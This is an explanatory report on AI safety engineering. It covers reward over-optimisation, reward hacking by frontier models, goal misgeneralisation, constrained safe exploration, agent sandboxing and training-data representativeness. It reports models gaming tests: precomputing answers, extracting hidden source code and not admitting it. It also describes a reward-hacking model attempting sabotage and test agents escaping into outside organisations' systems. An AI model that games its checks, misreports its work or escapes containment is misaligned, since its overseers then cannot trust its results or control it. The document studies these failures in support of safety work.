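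In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested their reward while training a language model to answer medical questions. A cheap model marked each answer against a list of criteria, and this mark was the reward. Every 20 training steps, that model and a stronger one from another developer both marked answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger model cost 20 times as much, so the team used it only for these checks.

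Both judges' scores for the answers rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%.

Opposite trends in the two judges' scores are better evidence than the size of the gap, because one judge may be more generous, but constant generosity cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge can also be wrong, and that its errors might change as the answers change. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks with an exact check. After 150 steps of training against a deliberately degraded checker, the checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

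The independent measure may level off instead of falling. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward levelled off in some models and dropped in others when cheating began. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three stronger judges as a reference, whose scores levelled off while the training reward kept rising. A team should therefore investigate a plateau as well as a decline.

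Yang and colleagues' remedy was to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always work. On a science test, the stronger judge's average mark late in training was 57.4% with about half the criteria left out, compared with 50.4% under ordinary training. However, ordinary training had reached 67.5% at its peak, so a team that stopped there would have had better answers than one that kept training with the remedy.

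If the team keeps the checkpoint where the independent measure peaks, its score will be slightly too high, because picking the best of 30 checkpoints lightly optimises that measure. For its final check, the team needs questions it didn't use to choose the checkpoint.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Over-optimisation happens when the proxy keeps improving during training but the true outcome gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this divergence at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

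The researchers worked with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Measuring the true outcome would have required many human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$, and recorded the gold score. In best-of-$n$, a language model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score.

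They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the true outcome improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak gain is 1.25, at about 1,400 candidate answers. With 60,000 candidates the gain drops to about 1.16, so the team would generate about 40 times as many answers and get a slightly worse result.

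Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. In the earlier example with bell-curve errors, the true value kept rising with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues point out that the fall they saw in the gold score requires a different distribution of errors or another kind of Goodhart failure.

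Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More recent work links the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, in a simplified model, a limit on the true gain $\Delta$ that is roughly:

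$$\Delta \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of preference comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence the team allows, $\sigma$ the spread in the true quality of answers, and $p$ the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If $K$ is below $\log(pM)$, the team could gain more by optimising further. Above that value, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

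Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ well, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 versus 0.992). Either way, extra data helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, so a team should treat the formula as a guide to when to start checking.

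### Reward hacking in frontier models

The most capable language models now cheat in many tests, but the rates vary widely. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, gives early counts for OpenAI's model o3 on two sets of tasks. In one set, made up of AI research problems, METR counted 39 cheating runs out of 128. When the problem was to make a program run faster, o3 cheated in all 21 runs, for example by computing the answer in advance and storing it. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in the research problems as in the other set. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function for the research problems, though they may also have been harder.

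Unclear instructions seem to increase reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, found far more of it on ambiguous problems in every model. Rates fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but these models may be cheating on harder tasks instead.

Cheating can also ruin the measurement of what a model is able to do. METR (2026) tried in June to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

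| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

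NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, so a team cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated instead of monitoring it.

CheatBench, a newer test from the Center for AI Safety, places a file with the finished answer within the agent's reach. It covers ten categories of task and doesn't expressly forbid agents to use the file, according to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*. "Cheating" is therefore a slightly harsh word for some of the results. In September 2026, cheating rates ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 11%, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model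 ‘cheats’* reported.

In December, the security company Gray Swan published rates from 25 scenarios of its own. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

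The same Claude model therefore has a rate of 11% in one test and 4.1% in another, and neither is its "true" rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling such figures because they depend on the task, the surrounding software and the opportunity to cheat. Low rates show that developers can reduce the behaviour in a given setting, but not that a model will behave equally well in another.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how much the setting affects whether agents cheat. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems that included a faulty test. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in a shared record.

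One sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted could also make a large difference. Of 68 single agents with an empty record who were told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record who were not told. Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures don't measure how often this happens at work. A team that plans to use agents together still has good reason to test them together.

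### When the objective is right and the model learns another goal

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to play well, but when the researchers moved the coin, it could miss the coin and still run skilfully to the end of the level.

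This is goal misgeneralisation. The reward correctly described what the designers wanted, but getting the coin and going to the end earned the same points in every training level, and the agent learned to go to the end. It remained competent in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

A team cannot detect this by asking Google's question about the objective, because a reviewer who reads "10 points for the coin" will correctly approve it. Ranking behaviours by hand would show no errors, and a search for exploits in the training levels would produce an agent that gets every coin. An independent count of coins would also match the reward, unless somebody changed the levels too.

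A test can show whether a system learned the wrong goal only if that goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. To design such tests, a team can list whatever always accompanied the reward in training, such as the wall or the coin's position, and change one item at a time. Similar changes during training can prevent the system from learning the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to collect them throughout the level.

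Adding a few unusual levels to training may not be enough, because training usually maximises the average score. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it. The agent scores 0 out of 10 on those levels but still averages 9.9 overall, so training barely penalises the mistake.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training which nearly maximises average reward can leave the wrong goal in place. Training that minimises the largest expected shortfall avoids this problem. Varshney recommended much the same rule for medical models. In small grid worlds, methods based on minimising this shortfall resisted misgeneralisation better than ordinary training on randomly varied levels, although they did not always find the ideal behaviour.

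Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every reward was accurate, but the models learned to choose by position. Sometimes a model's written reasoning supported a correct answer under another letter, but the model still chose A. Shuffling the options is an easy way to test for this.

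### Models trained on several objectives in turn

Developers usually train a general-purpose language model on several objectives in turn: first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, then to give answers people prefer, and often after that to pass automatic checks in subjects such as programming. A team that approves only the last objective still doesn't know what the model learned from the earlier ones.

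Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained some small agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and others to reach first one kind and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. Agents trained on two goals still favoured features of the first, even when those features no longer earned a reward. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change which objects the agent went for. These were tiny networks in 8-by-8 mazes, so the results are a reason to check large models but can't be used to predict what those models will do.

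Comparing a model before and after a training stage can reveal what the stage changed. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This is a single pair of models, but any developer can make the same comparison by saving a copy of the model after each stage and running the same tests on every copy.

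In a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Later safety training on ordinary chat prompts improved its behaviour in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

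Another Anthropic study, from August 2026, found a narrower effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but was no worse than the regular model on safety tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A team that tested such a model only in ordinary conversation would probably approve it.

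## How is exploration kept within safe limits?

Even with a perfect objective, a system can cause harm while it is still learning what the objective rewards. Suppose a coffee robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for every second it takes. Carrying the cup takes six seconds and throwing it takes two, so carrying earns 4 points and throwing earns 8. As with Google's barista, the objective is at fault, and the robot's makers can fix it by deducting 20 points for spilled coffee. Throwing then earns −12 points, so a fully trained robot will carry the cup.

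The robot still has to discover the penalty by trial and error. If one in a hundred of its actions is random, and one in fifty random actions is a throw, it will throw a cup about once every 5,000 actions. At 1,000 actions a shift, that is about once every five shifts, even though the objective is correct.

Google's question covers both these experiments and the solutions that a finished system proposes. Testers can look for bad solutions before release, and a person can often reject a proposed solution. But a real-world experiment has already happened by the time anyone can judge it, so the limits on it have to work from the first action.

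### Writing the limit down

Researchers often describe safe exploration as a constrained decision problem. At each step $t$ the system receives a reward $r_t$ for progress and a separate cost $c_t$ for harm, such as 1 for every spill. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The system looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit $d$:

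$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

The sums run over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. In many papers, later steps also count for less. With this form, a team that wants at most one crash in 500,000 kilometres can state that rate as the limit, instead of working out that it needs a crash penalty of 500 million points.

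A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so it can still permit many failures. For example, a limit of 0.01 expected violations per episode permits about 100 violations over 10,000 episodes. The average also doesn't show how harm is distributed. A policy with an expected cost of 25 might incur a cost of 25 in every episode, or 2,500 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. For this reason, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rejects expected-cost limits when a single failure would be catastrophic, and instead requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

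In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a compromise in which an episode's total cost must stay within the limit with a chosen probability. If that probability is 99%, one episode in a hundred may still exceed the limit, by any amount. The right form of constraint depends on the harm. Su and colleagues note that a power grid can tolerate brief excesses of some voltage limits, but most of its limits must hold at every instant.

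It also matters when the limit applies. Many methods enforce it only on the final policy and allow any number of violations during training, which final scores don't show. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tracked four methods during training on *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks. In a task where a humanoid robot had to obey a speed limit, all four finished with a cost below the limit of 25, but three had exceeded it during training. One of them, P3O, exceeded it by more than 25 on average.

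Some researchers now report the cost of collecting data separately from the cost of the resulting policy, as *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) does. On speed-limit tasks, its method kept the data-collection cost near or below the limit, while each rival had higher costs on at least one task. On a real robot, unlike a simulated one, the data-collection cost represents actual breakages.

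### Five ways to enforce a limit

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action limits | No single action goes outside a set range | Designers can tell in advance which actions are dangerous |
| A penalty tuned by a multiplier | Nothing, though the final average cost usually ends up near or below the limit | Violations during training are tolerable |
| A filter that replaces unsafe actions | No violations at all, if the filter is perfect | A model that predicts which situations lead to harm |
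| Gradual expansion from a safe policy | With high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode | A safe policy to start from, and a sound estimate of what the system doesn't yet know |
| Learning only from recorded data | No new actions in the real world during learning | Records that cover the situations and actions that matter |

Fixed limits are the simplest way to keep exploration safe. Google suggested that rules could require preset limits on how far a robot's actions may depart from its default settings without the user's explicit consent. A cap on the coffee robot's arm speed would be one such limit. If a system chooses from a list of options, programmers can remove the forbidden ones first, a technique researchers call action masking.

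Harm often comes from a series of individually harmless actions. A robot arm that can move only 5 centimetres per step can still push a cup a metre across a table and off the edge in 20 steps. Su and colleagues describe the same difficulty in power grids, where it is easy to restrict what a controller does but hard to keep the resulting voltages and power flows within bounds.

The multiplier method puts a price on harm and adjusts it during training. The system maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each batch of episodes the training program updates the multiplier $\lambda$:

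$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\}$$

Here $C$ is the average cost in the latest batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With a limit of 25 and $\eta=0.1$, a batch with an average cost of 35 raises the multiplier by 1, and one with an average cost of 15 lowers it by 1. The multiplier rises only after the harm has happened, so violations early in training are almost unavoidable. A refined version also accounts for how fast the cost is changing. In the training runs Tomilin and colleagues tracked, it violated the limit less than the basic version did in every task where either violated it. Su and colleagues still say that multiplier methods can encourage a system to respect a limit but can't guarantee that it will.

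### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would leave the system without a safe way out, even if it wouldn't cause an accident at the next step. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The filter therefore has to make the car brake by the time it is 40 metres from the wall.

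Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when an action could take the system outside the largest such set of situations. They prove that training behind a perfect filter is always safe, and that the best policy behind the filter earns as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. The filter never alters a safe action, so any safe policy works behind it exactly as before. Whatever policy the system learns, the actions that get through the filter are safe. The behaviours possible with the filter are therefore the same as those of safe policies without it, so the best achievable reward is also the same.

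In their simulated tasks, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and the filtered systems ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones. But the proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in a safe situation and that the rules of the environment never change. It depends mostly on the first assumption. An engineer could probably build a very good filter for a car on an empty test track, but I doubt anyone could build one for a robot in a kitchen full of children.

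Practical filters are approximate. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one from a model of the environment by calculating the risk of every action in every situation and blocking actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In a small grid world where the agent could slip into lava, an agent with a threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001 earned high rewards early in training but still committed a few violations. An agent without a filter kept violating the limit throughout training and still reached a reasonable reward, so a good reward is poor evidence that a system is safe.

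Filters can also slow learning. A common design replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the speed limit is 0.5 metres per second, proposals of 0.6, 2 and 5 metres per second all become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which proposal was closest to the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training with unmodified safeguards led to worse performance than unsafe training, even when the best action was safe. Adding an extra training term allowed one type of safeguard to match unsafe training, but learning was still slower with another type in a drone task.

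These results are consistent with the proof, because the proof concerns what a system can eventually achieve, and real projects run out of time and money. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the part of the system that estimates the value of actions should learn from the action carried out. Otherwise, it may credit a dangerous proposed action with the result of the safe action that replaced it.

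### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Teams often have a cautious policy that works, such as a robot's old hand-written program. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a safety net. Their method, SOOPER, learns a model of how the world responds to actions, along with an estimate of how uncertain the model is. Before each action $a$ in situation $s$, it makes this check (leaving out the lower weight on later costs):

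$$\text{cost so far}+\hat{Q}(s,a)<d$$

The term $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the system takes the action and then hands over to the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 25 and the system has already run up a cost of 10. If the estimate is 12, the total is 22 and the system may go ahead. If the estimate is 16, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes over. As data accumulates, the model becomes less uncertain and the estimate of 16 might fall to 13, which would allow the action. The range of permitted behaviour therefore grows without manual changes.

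The system does its riskier experiments inside the learned model. A simulated attempt ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the system receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. The system therefore learns to avoid a handover when it can safely do better on its own.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. They assume that the cautious policy is safe, that small changes in an action have limited effects and that the model's uncertainty estimates are sound. They tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within its limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one car and one course.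 The limit also applies only to average cost, and they leave stricter limits for particular situations to future work.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, set a limit that holds in every round of every episode. One of their examples is data-centre cooling, where long-established rules keep temperatures safe but may waste energy. If $J_h$ is the new policy's total cost after $h$ rounds and $J_h^\dagger$ is what the trusted policy's total would have been, they require:

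$$J_h\le(1+\lambda)J_h^\dagger+hb$$

The team chooses the allowances $\lambda$ and $b$. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed margin, unlike the multiplier. If the trusted policy would have cost 10 after 20 rounds, and the team sets $\lambda=0.1$ and $b=0.05$, the new policy may cost at most 12. This guarantee holds only if the team knows in advance how sharply costs and conditions can respond to an action, and the trusted policy keeps small disturbances from growing out of control. The limit is relative to the trusted policy, so when that policy would have done badly, the new one may do slightly worse.

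A team that can't risk any experiments can train on records of past operation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies methods that improve on the policy already in use but return to it where data is scarce. Adding a filter to that existing policy made the fallback safer. On the largest test problem, based on the game Pac-Man, the filtered methods scored better in their worst 1% of cases than the unfiltered methods did on average. However, records contain little information about untried actions, and a policy trained only on them isn't tested in real operation until it takes control.

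### What the limit costs in performance

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe-learning methods with an unconstrained one, PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each system trained for 500 million steps, and they repeated most experiments ten times. The basic multiplier method gave up very different amounts of reward from task to task:

| Task | Unconstrained: reward (cost) | Multiplier: reward (cost) | Reward lost |
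|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit, easiest level | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12) | 55% |
| Arm reaching a target, easiest level | 205.9 (84.8) | 100.2 (23.9) | 51% |
| Small robot reaching goals among hazards, easiest level | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | 6% |
| The same robot, hardest level | 25.7 (192.7) | 7.0 (18.8) | 73% |

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a humanoid rewarded for moving forward will earn less under a speed limit, but some comes from the method. On the hardest level of the hazard task, P3O earned 56.0 at a cost of 23.5, more than twice the reward of the unconstrained system, possibly because the hazards there include solid obstacles, which block a robot that doesn't avoid them.

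No method was best everywhere. The multiplier method kept within the limit in 96% of the combinations of task and level, but it seldom earned the highest reward. P3O most often earned the highest reward among the safe methods, but it kept within the limit in only 71% of combinations, sometimes exceeding it by just a fraction of a point. A method can also count as safe while achieving little, like the car that never left its parking space. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot had to walk with some feet off the ground, the multiplier method counted as safe with a reward of 0.0.

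A team should check how well it has tuned the training before deciding that safety limits reduce performance too much. On a block-pushing task, changing one ordinary setting raised the multiplier method's reward from about 25 to 81, while measured unsafe behaviour stayed just below the limit. The team should also use several runs per method, because the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% either side of the average score with two runs, compared with 22% with five.

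Tomilin and colleagues tested limits of 15, 25 and 35 with the multiplier method. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

### Starting in simulation

Google's advice to start in simulation suits most of these methods, because many of them violate safety limits early in training, and violations in a simulator do no real harm. A simulator also allows far more practice. At the race car's rate of 60 steps per second, a real machine would have to run nonstop for more than three months to complete 500 million steps. Developers can also make rare dangers more frequent in simulation, for example by putting a simulated child in the robot's path every few minutes.

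A simulator can reveal only the harms its makers included. If a simulated café has no customers, the simulation won't show that a thrown cup could hit someone. The simulated physics can also be wrong. Suppose a simulated car's brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, but on a wet road the real car's brakes slow it by only 4. From 20 metres per second, the simulated car stops in 40 metres but the real car needs 50, so a policy that learned to brake 41 metres from an obstacle will crash.

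Optimisation makes such errors more dangerous, because a system that earns reward for speed will learn to brake as late as it can. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, many policies finished with costs between 24 and 25 under a limit of 25, so even a small error in the simulator could put the real system over the limit. A sensible precaution is to train with a tighter limit than the real one and accept the lost reward.

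Training results can differ between simulators. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on closely matched versions of one task in their own simulator and an older one. In both, the reward ended near 3,000 and the cost around the limit, but training levelled off after about 1 million steps in one and about 1.9 million in the other. The cost also overshot the limit by more in the older simulator. The researchers attribute the differences partly to how the simulators handle contact between objects and partly to differences in the training programs.

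Wendl and colleagues assume a maximum error between simulation and reality, then look for a cautious policy that is safe for any error up to that maximum. This works if the assumed maximum is right, which only real measurements can show. Su and colleagues warn that a controller proven to respect a limit in theory may still break it in a real grid. They found that training on real equipment was relatively rare and mostly confined to low-risk settings such as managing energy in buildings.

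Advisory operation is a useful step between the simulator and full control. The system proposes actions, people decide whether to carry them out, and the team records every rejected proposal. If people correctly judge 1,000 independent proposals and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful proposals could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Advisory operation also misses errors that build up. Each time a person corrects an action, the system starts its next step from a situation the person helped to create. Without those corrections, it might drift into situations that never came up in the trial.

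A staged release can find those errors while few people are exposed to them. Suppose a fault causes one violation in every 100 episodes, and each of 50 sites runs 100 episodes a day. Releasing the system at every site would cause about 50 violations a day, while a trial at one site would cause about one. The team should decide beforehand which results would stop the release, because they may be tempted to explain away a bad week once the next site is ready.

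### Agents that use software tools

For an AI agent that works on a computer, the exploration space is the commands it can run, the files it can change, the accounts it can use and the other computers it can reach. Filtering commands is much harder than capping the speed of a robot arm, because a single command can start a program that takes thousands of further actions. Developers therefore also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain the effects of its actions.

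In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had reached real outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Anthropic disclosed the same month that models it was testing had reached the systems of three outside organisations, Anadolu Agency reported.

OpenAI paused frontier training in September after a further incident and restarted it on 1 October. On 23 October it described its changes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Frontier training and most evaluation now run without live internet access. Agents can still use browsers and other tools, but they work in an "offline world" of stored web pages and may communicate only with authorised agents.

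OpenAI also had its own agents look for ways to escape from isolated copies of its infrastructure. They found several weaknesses, and Engadget reports that OpenAI fixed flaws in the software that isolates agents and added monitoring for unauthorised collaboration. As with a search for exploits in an objective, a stronger agent may find a way out that these agents missed.

The new environment's protections include restricted containers, traffic filters, identity checks and systems that stop a run when they detect dangerous activity. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* explains that the environment keeps some outside connections because OpenAI needs them to operate and monitor its experiments. Outside evaluators have cautioned that they have not verified all the fixes.

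The September incident shows why a team should test its emergency stop as well as its barriers. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and that the run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff cancelled it about two and a half hours later.

Small risks add up over many training runs, as with expected-cost limits. If one run in 100,000 led to an escape, a developer doing a million runs would expect about ten escapes. A low rate per run is therefore not enough when a single escape can harm people outside the company.

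Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Isolation has drawbacks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off entirely would in effect mean stationing research teams inside them, and questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer pointed out that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which makes those environments harder to protect. OpenAI's use of stored web pages avoids some of these problems, because its researchers can work remotely while the models stay off the live internet.

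The offline world is also a simulator, with a simulator's limits. Stored pages don't respond to an agent's actions as live services do, and a model trained only on them may behave differently when it first uses the real internet. The later stages of release therefore have to catch more problems.

OpenAI set out such stages on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff begin to use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment for outside release. For agents that run continuously, it describes combining sandboxing, automatic review, separate agent identities and monitoring. It plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

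## How can a team tell whether training data reflects the current world?

The stored web pages in OpenAI's offline world will go out of date, and they leave out whatever nobody thought to store. Google's third question covers both problems. A team can look for gaps before launch by comparing its data with the conditions in which the system will work. The world can change after launch, so the team has to keep checking for as long as people use the system.

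### Representative of what?

Data can only be representative of a particular set of conditions. For the office robot, these might be "carpet and linoleum floors in our three buildings, between 6 pm and midnight, seen through this model of camera". Self-driving car engineers call such a description an operational design domain.

Once a team has written down the operating conditions, it can use a definition from statistics. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, call a sample representative if it contains the key characteristics of a population in similar proportions. In machine learning, the population is every input the system could receive under those conditions. The group included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF, whose products need strong evidence of safety before use.

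The conditions are hard to write down precisely. Delseny and colleagues give the example of "pedestrian", which a dictionary defines as a person going on foot. That leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" would include them, but it is vague, and every further definition replaces one vague word with another. In practice, the model learns the meaning from the photographs. If no photograph labelled "pedestrian" shows a wheelchair, the model learns a definition that nobody wrote or approved. Delseny and colleagues therefore treat the dataset as part of the system's specification and expect it to be as complete and consistent as any written requirement.

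The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts machine-learning researchers, who usually assume that the data already exists, with safety engineers, who specify the data they need before collecting it. The report calls for better tools for specifying and collecting data. Teams would work in rounds, collecting some data, studying how it varies, and then revising the specification.

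A spreadsheet is enough for a first attempt. Each row is one operating condition, and the columns give its expected share of use, the number of examples, where they came from and when they were collected. Google proposed similar records for its own datasets, covering the origin of the data, the demographics and the source of the labels. Some rows may have to stay blank. Google points out that a team may need to infer people's race to check a system for racial bias, but that some discrimination and privacy laws make this difficult.

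### Proportions and coverage

A dataset can have the right proportions and still contain too few examples of something important. Suppose one office floor in 1,000 has broken glass on it. The chance that $n$ independent random photographs include at least one such floor is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

This reaches 95% at about 3,000 photographs. A sample of that size contains three floors with glass on average.

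Three photographs of broken glass are too few to train a model to handle it, and far too few to measure the model's error rate. To conclude with 95% confidence that the robot errs on fewer than 1% of these floors, the team would need to test it on about 300 photographs of glass and find no errors. Finding that many would take about 300,000 random photographs. It would be much quicker to scatter glass on floors and photograph it, but the team would need to vary the glass, the floors and the lighting, because 300 pictures of one broken bottle provide little more evidence than a single picture.

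The staged photographs give good coverage but the wrong proportions, so the average error on them doesn't measure performance on an ordinary night. A team therefore often needs two test sets, one with everyday proportions to estimate the overall error and another with plenty of the rare cases that could do serious harm.

Delseny and colleagues review the usual ways to draw a sample. Applied to office floors, they look like this:

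| Method | What the team does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Gives every floor at every hour the same chance of selection | Rare conditions hardly appear |
| Stratified | Divides floors into types and samples at random within each | The types may ignore something that matters, such as lighting |
| Clustered | Picks a few buildings at random and photographs everything in them | The chosen buildings may differ from the rest |
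| Systematic | Photographs every 50th floor on a complete list | The list may be incomplete, or the interval may match a pattern in the building |
| Expert choice | Asks an experienced cleaner to pick typical and awkward floors | The data inherits the cleaner's blind spots |

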